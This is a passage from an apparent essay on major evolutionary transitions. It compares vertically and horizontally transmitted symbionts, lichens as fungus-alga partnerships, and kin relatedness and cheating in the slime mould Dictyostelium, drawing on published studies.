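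Each dawn, the squid expels 75 to 95 per cent of the bacteria into the sea, and the rest multiply to refill the crypts. A squid that lives longer releases more bacteria, so *V. fischeri* benefits from its host's survival. It benefits much less from its host's reproduction, because any *V. fischeri* in the water can colonise the young squid. A *V. fischeri* mutant that made squid sterile without shortening their lives would lose little, unlike a *Buchnera* mutant that did the same to aphids.

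The bean bug *Riptortus pedestris* takes up its symbiont, *Caballeronia*, from soil as a nymph. *Chemotaxis promotes early colonization and microbiogeography of Caballeronia insecticola* (Ishigami, Lirette and colleagues, 2026) describes a mucus-filled constriction in the bug's gut, only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. *Caballeronia* can swim through it into the crypts beyond, but *Escherichia coli* cannot. Once *Caballeronia* has arrived, the constriction closes completely.

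This filter is fairly coarse, and two related kinds of bacteria also get through. They can colonise the crypts if they have no competition, but *Caballeronia* outcompetes them when it is present. Ishigami and colleagues found that it reaches the crypts sooner, partly because it can follow chemical signals. Mutant cells without this ability did not gather near the constriction, whereas normal cells did. The method works well enough in nature. *Abundance and diversity of gut-symbiotic bacteria* (Jung and Lee, 2019) reports the symbiont in 93 per cent of 29 wild bean bugs overwintering in South Korea.

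Competition also sorts strains of *Caballeronia* between host species. In *Strict gut symbiont specificity in Coreoidea insects*, Lextrait, Joardar and colleagues (2025) raised bean bugs and dock bugs on the same soil. One subgroup made up 56 per cent of the bacteria in the bean bugs' crypts and 16 per cent in the dock bugs'. A second made up 61 per cent in the dock bugs' crypts and was absent from the bean bugs'. Bean bugs also laid more eggs with their natural symbiont than with either of the other two strains tested.

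A host that relies on competition between bacteria needs the winning strains to be useful, but a new strain can win without helping the host. In *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* (2026), laboratory-made symbionts outcompeted a stinkbug's natural ones, but bugs that carried them laid fewer eggs.

### Partner choice and sanctions

Hosts can deal with unhelpful partners through partner choice or sanctions. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) define partner choice as any mechanism that detects suitable partners before the relationship begins. Sanctions come afterwards, when the host cuts the resources of partners that perform badly. The squid's mucus and the bean bug's constriction are forms of partner choice. But Thieme and Nishiguchi report that the squid also rejects *V. fischeri* that stop producing light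 after entering it.

Westhoek and colleagues tested both mechanisms in peas. Like other legumes, peas house soil bacteria called rhizobia in nodules on their roots. The rhizobia convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. The researchers disabled one gene needed for nitrogen fixation to create a strain that took the food but supplied no nitrogen, and was otherwise identical to the normal strain. They gave peas the two strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1. The normal strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture almost exactly, so the plants had shown no partner choice. But nodules with the non-fixing strain grew to less than half the area of the others, which suggests that the plants gave them fewer resources.

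Timing explains the difference. Rhizobia fix no nitrogen until they are inside a nodule, so the plant cannot assess their performance when they enter. Westhoek and colleagues also argue that if a plant evolved to recognise one kind of cheat, it would have no defence against the next mutation, and bacteria evolve much faster than peas. A plant that responds to a shortage of nitrogen can sanction any strain that fails to supply it, whatever the mutation.

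A plant's response to a strain also depends on which other strains it hosts. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, used a strain that fixes nitrogen at about 30 per cent of the normal rate. Nodules housing this strain contained fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant also hosted the normal strain than when its only other partner was a strain that fixed no nitrogen.

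It is less clear how much sanctions reduce the bacteria's reproduction. After 28 days, the sanctioned nodules contained as many bacteria capable of reproducing as before, although the cells were smaller. In an earlier study with the same strains, the number of live bacteria fell sharply by day 56. Westhoek and colleagues also cite an experiment on soybeans in which non-fixing rhizobia had lost no fitness after five weeks. Sanctions save the plant's resources, but they control conflict over evolutionary time only if cheats leave fewer descendants in the soil.

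A cheat might also avoid sanctions by sharing a nodule with a productive strain. Underwood and colleagues found that peas sanctioned mixed nodules as a whole, treating both strains alike. But *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) reports that peas impose sanctions within mixed nodules, so the matter is unsettled. If sanctions apply only to whole nodules, they work best when one bacterium founds each nodule, because the plant then rewards or starves a single clone. About 2 per cent of nodules were mixed in Westhoek and colleagues' experiment, but other studies have found more than 20 per cent.

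Pea nodules also contain a reproductive division of labour, which Queller's table rules out for egalitarian transitions. The bacteria that fix nitrogen swell into bacteroids, which can never return to independent life, while undifferentiated bacteria in the same nodule can escape into the soil when it dies. In a nodule with one founder, the bacteroids are clones of the cells that escape, so selection can favour their sterility under Hamilton's rule. But the plant triggers the change and may be the main beneficiary. Either way, the division of labour is among the bacteria, so the table is still correct that there is none between the plant and the rhizobia.

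Queller and Strassmann count squid and *V. fischeri* as an organism but place legumes and rhizobia among societies, where both cooperation and conflict are high. Neither symbiont is inherited, so the distinction depends on how the partners behave.

### How inheritance degrades a symbiont

Inherited symbionts can accumulate slightly harmful mutations. *V. fischeri* and rhizobia mostly avoid this because free-living bacteria belong to huge populations whose members can exchange DNA. Most inherited symbionts pass only from mother to offspring, never exchange DNA with other lines and have populations limited by the number of hosts. Bennett and Moran explain that chance can then spread mutations that selection would remove from a larger population.

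Suppose the *Buchnera* in one line of aphids has a damaged gene A and the *Buchnera* in another has a damaged gene B. If the two could exchange DNA, some of their descendants would have working copies of both genes. Since they cannot, the only bacteria with both genes intact are those whose ancestors never acquired either mutation. If chance eliminates these, exchange cannot bring back that combination. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet because the damage builds up in one direction.

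Hosts then evolve to compensate, which makes further gene losses harmless to the host. The genomes of mealybugs and psyllids, for example, now contain genes for building their symbionts' outer envelopes, and the symbionts have lost most of their own genes for this. Some inherited symbionts have fewer than 150 genes. Bennett and Moran call this process an evolutionary rabbit hole. This decay can also restrict where the host lives, because the symbiont's damaged proteins are less stable in heat, and temperatures that an aphid survives can kill its *Buchnera*.

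The genomes of inherited symbionts decay because of a lack of genetic exchange, not because of inheritance alone. An earthworm symbiont inherited from both parents still takes in foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. Most insect symbionts have no foreign DNA with which to repair their genomes, and many hosts can escape the effects of decay only by acquiring a new symbiont. In grain weevils, a newer bacterium has replaced one that colonised their ancestors 125 million years ago, but the newer bacterium's genome has begun to decay in the same way.

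Cicadas inherited the bacterium *Sulcia* from an ancestor that lived more than 270 million years ago. *Sulcia*'s original partner has disappeared from cicadas, and another bacterium, *Hodgkinia*, has replaced it. In 2014 James Van Leuven, John McCutcheon and colleagues discovered that *Hodgkinia* had split into two lineages inside one South American cicada. Each had lost genes that the other kept, so the cicada needed both to do what one had done before. *Hodgkinia* is even more fragmented in periodical cicadas, which take 13 or 17 years to mature. Matthew Campbell and colleagues reported in 2017 that its genome in each of these species consists of at least 20 small circles of DNA, some of them in different cells.

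Such a split need not benefit the cicada. If some *Hodgkinia* cells lose gene A and others lose gene B, a cicada with both kinds still gets both products, but it now needs both kinds. Its eggs must receive every lineage, including rare ones. In 2018 Campbell's group found that cicadas with more complex *Hodgkinia* put up to six times as many *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg. This widens the bottleneck between generations, and Bennett and Moran suggest that small founding populations are one way for hosts to limit selfish symbionts.

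Other cicadas have lost *Hodgkinia* altogether. Yu Matsuura and colleagues examined 24 Japanese species in 2018. All had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 instead had yeast-like fungi closely related to fungi that parasitise cicadas.

When a cicada species dies out, its *Hodgkinia* dies out too, but a cicada species can outlive its *Hodgkinia* if it acquires a substitute in time. This also complicates Queller's claim that egalitarian partners are not fungible. An individual cicada cannot swap its *Hodgkinia* for a fungus, but fungi have replaced *Hodgkinia* more than once in cicada evolution.

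### Starting inheritance in the laboratory

Researchers can now observe the start of vertical transmission. Some strains of the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* naturally carry the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* and cannot form spores without it. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) injected the bacterium through a microscopic hollow needle into a strain that normally lacks it. A few of the resulting spores contained bacteria. They selected those spores, grew new fungus from them and repeated the process for ten rounds.

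At first, only 0.01 per cent of spores carried bacteria, and 6.3 per cent of these germinated, compared with 63 per cent of spores without bacteria. By round ten, up to 24 per cent of spores carried bacteria, and 75 per cent of these germinated. The researchers found mutations only in the fungus. When they injected the original bacteria into the evolved fungus, its spores germinated about as well as those of the evolved pair, so the host had done most of the adapting.

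The partnership still depended on the sorting. Without it, the bacteria almost vanished from the original pair in one round and from the evolved pair in four or five. Imperfect transmission explains much of this. If a quarter of a colonised fungus's spores carry the bacterium, and those spores do as well as the others, only about one spore in a thousand will carry it after five rounds. Inheritance lasts only if transmission is nearly perfect or colonised hosts do better than the rest.

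A poorly matched partner may not be inherited at all. In *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025) found that *E. coli* multiplied so fast that the fungus walled it off, and none reached the spores. They had more success with *Ralstonia pickettii*, a mostly free-living bacterium. Over as many as 20 rounds of selection for its presence, the fungus's defences relaxed and colonised spores germinated more often. They describe this as a shift from antagonism to commensalism, in which the host is neither helped nor harmed. But the bacterium still seems to harm the fungus. Colonised fungus grew more slowly in later rounds, and after 28 days without food only 1 of 288 colonised spores germinated, compared with 93 of 288 without bacteria.

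### Whether a transition needs vertical transmission

The broadest evidence comes from *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017), which collected experiments on 106 host-bacteria partnerships and compared the hosts' fitness with and without their symbionts. Removing a vertically transmitted symbiont reduced fitness by 52 per cent on average, and removing a horizontally transmitted one by 21 per cent. For symbionts that supply nutrients, the figures were 61 and 19 per cent.

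The difference remained when Fisher and colleagues allowed for relatedness among the hosts or among the symbionts, but the 95 per cent credible intervals in these analyses included zero. The data also cannot show whether inheritance leads to dependence or hosts evolve reliable inheritance for symbionts they already need. Among the 54 partnerships they could date, older ones showed no more dependence than younger ones. This counts against the idea that horizontal partnerships involve less dependence merely because they are younger.

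There are exceptions in both directions. Aphids reliably inherit the defensive bacterium *Regiella*, but removing it does them no appreciable harm. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* cannot live without bacteria that it acquires from the sea. The leaffooted bug *Leptoglossus zonatus* gets *Caballeronia* from soil. *Spatial and Temporal Structure of Environmentally‐Acquired Caballeronia Symbionts of a Leaffooted Bug* (2026) reports that without the bacterium, only about a third of nymphs reach adulthood and none reproduce. Failing to acquire it is a real danger because the bug often lives in trees. In *Acquisition of an obligate environmental symbiont may be limited in the arboreal environment*, Sullivan, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested whether nymphs could find the bacterium in pomegranate canopies, and concluded that their chances there may be limited.

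Horizontal transmission can even favour helpful symbionts. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits provided by microbial symbionts*, modelled cases in which the bacteria that help their hosts most also spread best between hosts, for example because hosts choose them. In these cases, more opportunity for horizontal transmission favoured mutualism, and vertical transmission could inhibit it. Acquiring symbionts from the environment can also give hosts new abilities quickly. According to *Detoxifying symbionts in agriculturally important pest insects* (2016), bean bugs may become resistant to an insecticide within one generation by picking up soil bacteria that break it down.

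Horizontal partners can therefore achieve close cooperation, specialised organs and complete dependence on the host's side, but they do not pass on their combination. Suppose a squid acquires an unusually bright strain of *V. fischeri* and has twice as many young as its neighbours. Its young hatch without bacteria and collect whatever is in the water. The bright strain may have become more common there, but every squid nearby has the same access to it. Selection can still improve the squid and the bacteria separately.

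Figs and fig wasps are a harder test, because neither can reproduce without the other. The wasps pollinate the figs, and wasp larvae develop inside them. Some trees also sanction the wasps by aborting figs that received too little pollen. Queller and Strassmann count the pair as an organism. Yet a young female wasp leaves the fig where she developed and usually enters one on another tree, so no particular combination of tree and wasp reproduces. By definition, the partners in a major transition must reproduce as parts of the same larger whole. Partners that meet anew in each generation do not satisfy that condition, even if they depend on each other.

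Vertical transmission is therefore necessary for an egalitarian transition, but *Regiella* and *Hodgkinia* show that it does not guarantee that the transition will last. Mitochondria have also passed from parent to offspring for a very long time, but they have not decayed as insect symbionts do. Bennett and Moran point to two differences. In animals, selection in the female germ line removes many mitochondria with harmful mutations before they reach the next generation. And most of the genes that control mitochondrial replication have moved into the nucleus, where a mutation that harms the cell is less likely to be passed on. Insect symbionts still carry many of their own replication genes, so a mutant can multiply faster than its neighbours while harming the host.

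## Lichens

A lichen consists of a fungus and a photosynthetic partner, usually a green alga and sometimes a cyanobacterium. Aphids always inherit *Buchnera*, and squid always collect *V. fischeri* from the sea, but lichen fungi can acquire their partners either way. Some lichens shed fragments that contain both partners and also release spores that contain only the fungus. The same lichen can therefore look like a completed egalitarian transition or a temporary association, depending on which offspring a biologist follows.

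### How a lichen forms

A germinating fungal spore sends out threads called hyphae. If they meet a suitable alga, they surround its cells and build a body, the thallus, that neither partner forms alone. In a typical leafy lichen, tightly packed hyphae make up an outer skin, the cortex, and the algae sit just beneath it, close to the light. The algae release sugars or sugar alcohols, which the fungus absorbs.

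The partners in a lichen are far from equal. *Microbial occurrence and symbiont detection in a global sample of lichen metagenomes* (Tagirdzhanova, Saary and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the fungus and its mucilage have about ten times the mass of the alga. The fungus has no known free-living growth stage in nature, whereas most of the green algae regularly occur outside lichens. *Lichens redefined as complex ecosystems* (Hawksworth and Grube, 2020) notes that a few fungi form lichens only under certain conditions, but in every lichen the main fungus determines the architecture of the thallus.

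### Two ways to reproduce

Lichens that reproduce vegetatively break into pieces or make special packets, such as soredia, which are powdery clusters of algal cells wrapped in hyphae. In sexual reproduction, the fungus releases spores, and each young fungus has to find an alga. *Complex Interaction Networks Among Cyanolichens of a Tropical Biodiversity Hotspot* describes the trade-off in the last row of this table.

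| | Vegetative reproduction | Fungal spores |
|---|---|---|
| What disperses | Fungus and alga together | Fungus alone |
| Young fungus | A copy of its parent, apart from mutations | Usually a new combination of genes |
| Source of the alga | The parent lichen | Wherever the spore lands |
| Transmission of the alga | Vertical | Horizontal |
| Effect on the partnership | Keeps a compatible pair together | Allows new pairings, but fails if no compatible alga is nearby |

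That failure may be common in the lungwort, *Lobaria pulmonaria*, a large leafy lichen of old trees. *Discovery of long‐distance gamete dispersal in a lichen‐forming ascomycete* reports that few new lungworts became established on thousands of trees over a decade, even though the spores can travel far. The fungus pairs with only one species of green alga, and no other lichen in the study area could supply it. Spores may therefore have landed on suitable trees and died because they lacked the alga.

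When a lungwort lichen spreads by fragments, it passes on its own fungus and alga together, as an aphid passes on its *Buchnera*. When it spreads by spores, it passes on only the fungus, so its offspring must acquire an alga from their surroundings, as young squid acquire their luminous bacteria. The parent lichen is equally well integrated in both cases.

The alga in a lichen can affect how the lichen reproduces. The fungus *Lecanographa amylacea* can live with either of two very different kinds of alga, and *Photobiont switching causes changes in the reproduction strategy and phenotypic dimorphism* attributes differences in its form and reproduction to switching between them. With one kind, *Trebouxia*, the fungus makes soredia. It may take this alga from a neighbouring lichen, *Chrysothrix candelaris*, by growing into it. In one specimen, the two lichens had merged without a border, and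 *L. amylacea* contained the same alga as its neighbour.

### How often the partners separate

If a lichen reproduced only by fragments, genetic differences among its fungi would closely match those among its algae. Dal Grande, Widmer and colleagues (2012), in *Vertical and horizontal photobiont transmission within populations of a lichen symbiosis*, looked for departures from this pattern in the lungwort, which reproduces mostly vegetatively. A mismatch can mean that a fungus has changed partners, but mutations that accumulate as lichens grow can also cause one. Such mutations accounted for 30 per cent of the pairwise comparisons in the alga and 15 per cent in the fungus.

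The evidence for switching came from pairs of lichens with identical algae. In 7.7 per cent of these pairs, sexual recombination explained the difference between the fungi. A fragment cannot produce a recombined fungus, so at least one fungus in such a pair probably descends from a spore that took up an alga already living nearby. Because the figure is a percentage of pairs, it does not measure how often new lichens acquire new algae.

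Even a low rate of switching algae would matter over time. If one new lichen in 20 started with a different alga from its parent's, only about 8 per cent of lineages would keep the original partnership for 50 generations. Fungus and alga can therefore look inseparable within one wood even though their family trees match poorly.

Lichens that rarely or never reproduce sexually also switch algae. Werth and Sork (2010) cite evidence of horizontal transmission in asexual and nearly asexual lichen fungi. *Sharing of photobionts in sympatric populations of Thamnolia and Cetraria lichens* finds that two distantly related groups share algae, although both spread mainly or entirely vegetatively. Occasional spores could explain this. Established lichens may also take in new algae, as corals do, but researchers have yet to prove this. The *L. amylacea* specimens suggest it is possible, because the fungus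 seems to acquire algae as it grows.

Across larger areas, the genetic match between partners is looser but still visible. *European phylogeography of the epiphytic lichen fungus Lobaria pulmonaria* compares about 4,300 lungworts from 142 populations. Genetic variation in the fungus and the alga follows broadly similar geographical patterns, except in some areas that the lichen recolonised after the last ice age. Partner switching may explain the exceptions, but an additional ice-age refuge for the fungus or different mutation rates in the partners may also explain them.

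Broad agreement is also weaker evidence of joint inheritance than it seems, because two species that spread separately from the same refuges could show similar patterns. *Phylogenetic congruence of lichenised fungi and algae is affected by spatial scale* lists joint dispersal as one reason the partners' family trees might match, and free-living algae as a reason they might not. The trees could also match if each partner evolved in response to the other, but the study notes that there is little evidence of this in lichens.

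### Whether there is a third partner

In 2016 Toby Spribille and colleagues reported that many lichens contain a second fungus. They wanted to know why some specimens of a hair-like lichen, *Bryoria*, are brown and others yellow, although both have the same main fungus and the same alga. They compared RNA from 15 specimens collected in Montana. The activity of the main fungus and the alga hardly differed between the colours, but the yellow specimens had more RNA from a yeast. The yeast was a basidiomycete, from the group of fungi that includes mushrooms, whereas the main fungus is an ascomycete.

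Fluorescent probes showed the yeast cells in the cortex. Spribille's group then found related yeasts in 42 of the 56 genera they sampled from the Parmeliaceae, a large lichen family. They suggested that the yeasts might help build the cortex, which would explain why lichens grown in the laboratory from one fungus and one alga rarely develop a proper cortex. The experiment did not show whether the yeasts cause the yellow colour or just grow well in yellow lichens.

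Lendemer, Keepers and colleagues (2019) later found far fewer yeasts. In *A taxonomically broad metagenomic survey of 339 species spanning 57 families*, they sequenced all the DNA in 413 lichen samples from the southern Appalachian Mountains and detected the yeasts in only nine of the 339 species (2.7 per cent). They acknowledged that deeper sequencing might have found more, but also suggested that the yeasts could be parasites that infect lichens when conditions suit them.

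Tagirdzhanova and colleagues then reanalysed the Appalachian survey's data along with data from other studies. They found traces of this class of yeasts in 112 of 375 samples, about 30 per cent, and in 41 per cent of the samples from the Parmeliaceae and similar lichens. They attribute the survey's low rate to shallow sequencing. All 62 samples that yielded no usable genome, even from the main fungus, came from that survey. But many deeply sequenced lichens also had no trace of the yeasts, so these lichens probably lack them.

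The yeasts' distribution also counts against a necessary role. Hawksworth and Grube describe a study of six lichen species at 25 sites in Switzerland and Estonia. Each lichen species had much the same algae in both countries, but the yeasts differed and were much less specific to particular lichens. If yeasts helped build the cortex, their presence should also vary with thallus structure. *Amplicon sequencing reveals host-associated lineages of Cystobasidiomycetes (Basidiomycota, Pucciniomycotina) in Arthoniales* finds yeasts that associate with particular hosts in another group of lichens, but no link to thallus structure.

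Bacteria are more widespread. In the same 375 samples, Tagirdzhanova and colleagues detected one bacterial family, the Acetobacteraceae, in 99 per cent, and two others in 97 and 95 per cent. They also found the Acetobacteraceae in 97 per cent of 243 further samples. Hawksworth and Grube report that the lungwort's vegetative propagules contain bacteria as well as the fungus and alga, so part of its bacterial community passes vertically to the next generation.

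Neither frequency nor inheritance shows that the lichen needs these bacteria. The sequencing method also detected green algae in nearly all the lichens that microscopists had classified as having only cyanobacteria, perhaps because stray cells were growing on the surface. The case for counting the bacteria as partners would be stronger if they did something that the fungus and alga cannot. They might supply biotin, a vitamin that most lichen fungi seem unable to make. Tagirdzhanova and colleagues found 13 samples with detailed enough genomes in which the fungus lacked the biotin pathway. All 13 contained both bacteria and algae that could probably make the vitamin, so the algae may meet the fungus's needs without the bacteria.

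### Three classifications of the same body

Wilmsen and Kost classify lichens as completed transitions, alongside aphids and *Buchnera*. They require the partners to form a single physiological system and a single line of descent, and say that lichens meet the second condition because fungus and alga are inherited together in vegetative reproduction. But the study they cite, by Dal Grande and colleagues, found that the partners also separate. Wilmsen and Kost propose testing shared descent by comparing the partners' family trees, which would match poorly for fungi that share algae with distant relatives. They also allow a living thing to change category during its life cycle, so a lichen would count as a completed transition when it spreads by fragments and as a union of separately evolving partners when it spreads by spores.

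Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revises his list of major transitions to include a column for limited ones, which formed and maintained new units but did not lead to a vast diversification of life. Lichens appear in this column, in the row for multicellularity. Szathmáry says that such cases have "remained in bud so far" and may still lead to one. The diversity of lichen-forming fungi is a possible objection, but these fungi have far more species than their algae do, so most of the diversification has occurred in one partner. Biologists also classify lichens by their fungi, and the partnership has no scientific name of its own.

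Szathmáry also explains why a lichen cannot have the reproductive division of labour found in animals. An animal's fertilised egg can produce every kind of cell in the body, including the sterile ones, but a fungal cell cannot produce an algal cell, so both of the lichen's lineages must keep reproducing.

Queller and Strassmann count lichens as organisms because the partners cooperate closely and show little conflict. In their slides, they use lichens as a counterexample to several supposed requirements for being an organism, including development from a single cell and joint inheritance, whether over one generation or evolutionary time. The partners "do not necessarily cospeciate", meaning that the algal lineage can split without the fungal lineage also splitting.

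These classifications conflict less than they seem to. Lichens could be well-integrated organisms, pass on both partners in some of their offspring and still have had a limited effect on the history of life. The claim that the transition is complete is the hardest to defend, because most of the algae can still live and reproduce outside lichens, although most of the fungi grow and produce spores only in them.

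### Whether the fungus is a farmer

The fungus houses the algae, determines the shape of the thallus and takes much of the sugar they make. The arrangement resembles a farm, with the algae as the crop, but it could still be an egalitarian transition, because the partners need not be equals as long as both keep reproducing. Algal cells divide inside the growing thallus and travel in soredia, and some probably escape to live on their own.

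Farming is a greater problem for the claim that lichens are organisms, because that claim requires each partner to have evolved to benefit the other. The fungus has plainly evolved to house algae, but the algae may release sugar only because of what the fungus does to them. Tagirdzhanova and colleagues say it is still unclear what the algae receive in return.

The partners' interests also differ over reproduction. Spores use sugar from the algae but carry no algal genes, whereas soredia carry the genes of both partners. An alga in a thallus therefore gains more from soredia, while the fungus can gain from either. Low conflict in a lichen might mean that the partners' interests mostly coincide, or that the algae cannot resist. To tell which, biologists would need to know whether algae in lichens leave more descendants than their free-living relatives. If they leave fewer, and fungi keep replacing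 them from free-living populations, the algae are closer to captives than to partners.

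## Slime moulds and myxobacteria

In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, some cells die without reproducing and help others reproduce, whereas both partners in a lichen keep reproducing. The species spends most of its life as single amoebae in forest soil, eating bacteria and dividing. When amoebae run out of food, they release a chemical that attracts others. About 10,000 of them gather in a mound, which lengthens into a slug a few millimetres long and crawls toward heat and light (*Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, Washington University in St. Louis). When the slug stops, the front fifth of its cells die and form a stalk. The other cells move up the stalk and become spores.

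Any amoeba close enough can join a mound, so unrelated cells can form a group, as in egalitarian transitions. Yet the group has a sterile caste, which Queller's table lists only for fraternal groups. *Trait heritability in major transitions*, which counts aggregation as egalitarian, accepts that all the cells in a fruiting body (the stalk and its spores) can be genetically uniform, but calls this "probably uncommon". Whether *Dictyostelium* is fraternal, like animals, or egalitarian, like the union of host and mitochondrion, therefore depends partly on how genetically uniform wild fruiting bodies are.

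### Relatedness in wild fruiting bodies

In his 2000 paper on relatedness, Queller wrote that slime mould clones mix freely, and they do in the laboratory. When he and Strassmann mixed amoebae from two wild clones, each fruiting body contained both clones, and some clones supplied more than their share of the spores.

But nobody had measured relatedness in wild fruiting bodies until *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gilbert, Foster, Queller and colleagues, 2007). The team collected fruiting bodies in Virginia, mostly from deer dung. They first took DNA from 88 whole fruiting bodies and found a single clone in 68 of them. The other 20 were chimeras, with cells from more than one lineage. This method could not show each clone's share of a chimera, so the team assumed equal shares, which gives the lowest relatedness, and calculated an average of 0.86.

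They then grew 1,039 spores separately from another 75 fruiting bodies to estimate each clone's share. Only six of the 75 were chimeras and average relatedness was 0.975, so genetic uniformity is normal, at least in this population.

### How many clones altruism can bear

Suppose a group contains n unrelated clones in equal numbers, thoroughly mixed. A random cell belongs to the same clone as a given stalk cell with probability 1/n, in which case the two are related by 1. Otherwise they are related by 0. The average is therefore

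r = 1/n

A cell that joins the stalk bears the cost itself, so Hamilton's rule is r × b > c. With n equally common clones, r = 1/n, and the condition becomes b/c > n. If there are five clones, a stalk cell that could have become one spore must add more than five surviving spores by dying, because only one in five of them will carry its genes.

If the clones are unequal, r is the sum of the squares of their shares. Two clones in a ratio of 80 to 20 give r = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Gilbert and colleagues found the same average within their six chimeras. The table applies the rule to each estimate in their paper, including an earlier one for amoebae from the same pinch of soil.

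| Cells sampled | Relatedness | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Amoebae in 0.2 grams of soil | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Spores in chimeric fruiting bodies | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Whole fruiting bodies (minimum estimate) | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Spores in all fruiting bodies | 0.975 | 1.03 |

If fruiting bodies were as mixed as the soil samples, a stalk cell's death would have to produce almost two extra spores for each one lost. Actual fruiting bodies are less mixed, so the requirement is hardly stricter than in an animal.

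High relatedness also limits cheats, cells that benefit from the stalk without contributing their share. Gilbert and colleagues tested a laboratory mutant that lacks the gene *fbxA*. Its cells are more likely than normal cells to become spores when the two are mixed, but the mutant makes few or no spores on its own. The mutant's share rose at every proportion they tried, but groups with more mutants produced fewer spores overall. From these two effects, they calculated that a rare mutant can spread only if relatedness is below about 0.25, the level in a group of four equally common clones. Relatedness in wild fruiting bodies is far higher. They also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally.

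High relatedness protects the fruiting body from destructive cheats, but cheats that do little harm may persist. Gilbert and colleagues considered a mutant that never enters the stalk, in a species where a quarter of the cells normally do. In a chimera, all the mutant's cells become spores, compared with three quarters of normal cells, so it produces a third more spores per cell. If 92 per cent of fruiting bodies are clonal, the mutant has this advantage in only 8 per cent of them. It can then spread only if it loses less than about 3 per cent of its spores when it fruits alone. The proportion of clonal fruiting bodies is uncertain, so this limit could be as high as 17 per cent.

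There is some evidence of such low-level conflict in nature. Strassmann, in *Arms races and cooperation among amoebae in the wild* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018), says that stalk cells die for their relatives, but that genes under competing selection switch on when a fruiting body contains non-relatives. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* (2022), note that one study found rapid evolution in the genes whose activity changes in chimeras, as expected in an arms race between clones, but another did not.

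### What keeps clones apart

Much of the separation between clones requires no kin recognition. An amoeba reproduces by splitting in two, so one that lands in a patch of bacteria fills the patch with copies of itself. When the food runs out, each amoeba's nearest neighbours are mostly members of its own clone. Jahan and colleagues report that in the laboratory, founding spores need to be only a couple of millimetres apart to produce patches of high relatedness, even though amoebae can crawl. Clones that start out mixed can also separate as they grow. Only cells at the edge of an expanding colony have room to divide, and the descendants of a few of them eventually fill whole sectors.

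*Fine scale spatial ecology drives kin selection relatedness* (2016) finds that amoebae in soil are sparse and patchy at the millimetre scale, and concludes that this can explain the uniformity of wild fruiting bodies. This patchiness may also explain why relatedness is much lower in soil samples than in fruiting bodies, since even 0.2 grams of soil could include several patches.

*Dictyostelium* also has a recognition system. The genes *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* code for proteins on the cell surface, and both vary greatly between clones. Amoebae with compatible proteins stick together, while those with sufficiently different versions separate inside the mound and form their own slugs. The slugs can later fuse, so this separation does not always keep a fruiting body clonal.

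Even temporary separation can exclude a cheat. Jahan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a mutant that could not fruit alone failed to enter the final fruiting body when its *tgr* versions were incompatible with those of the cells it would have exploited. Separation works only against cheats from other clones, because a cheat that has just arisen by mutation has the same *tgr* genes as the cells around it, so they cannot recognise it.

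Some related species sort by kinship more thoroughly than *Dictyostelium discoideum*. Mehdiabadi, Jack and colleagues found in *Kin preference in a social microbe* that *D. purpureum* prefers to form groups with its own kin. *D. discoideum* sorts only weakly in the laboratory, so patchy growth probably does more than kin recognition to keep relatedness high.

### Cheating at low relatedness

Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues removed the effect of patchy growth in an experiment described in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (2011). They started 24 lines from one laboratory clone. In each round, they spread about a million thoroughly mixed spores on a plate with bacteria and let the spores hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies. They then collected and mixed the new spores for the next round.

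All the amoebae were almost genetically identical, but mixing surrounded each new mutant with cells that lacked its mutation, so relatedness was low at the mutated gene. In a patch growing without mixing, the mutant's neighbours would have included many of its own descendants.

After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the two were mixed. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer fruit alone, and in one line 69 per cent could not. These clones survived only by joining amoebae that could still build a fruiting body.

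The mutants might have spread by feeding or dividing faster rather than by cheating. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, tested this with lines that they also mixed thoroughly but moved to fresh plates every 48 hours, before the cells could fruit. Of 2,060 clones from these lines and their ancestors, none had lost the ability to fruit, although about 3 per cent built misshapen fruiting bodies. The comparison is imperfect because these lines came from different strains, but it suggests that the original mutants gained their advantage during the social stage. Walker and colleagues also sequenced the original lines and found mutations in the gene *grlG* in 14 of the 24. So many independent mutations in one gene are strong evidence of selection, though it is unclear what the gene does.

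Kuzdzal-Fick's team also asked whether starting each group from one cell would be enough to stop such cheats. In each of 90 lines, they repeatedly picked one amoeba at random and let it multiply on a new plate. The amoebae never fruited during this process, so selection did nothing to preserve their ability to fruit. After almost a thousand generations, every line could still fruit. With no losses in roughly 100,000 opportunities, the rate of loss is probably below 3 in 100,000 per generation.

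The team used the mutation rate and the strength of selection to calculate that a group founded by one amoeba could divide for at least 100 generations before destructive cheats became a threat. A human body of about 30 trillion cells requires only about 45 doublings. The team did not test this calculation by letting groups with single-cell founders compete over many rounds.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, made a more direct comparison by evolving two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, one that could fuse with other individuals and one that could not. Cooperation remained high in the variant that could not fuse. Spore yield in the other variant fell to about a third of its original level on average, because mutants that invested less in the body did well by fusing with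 fungi that invested more.

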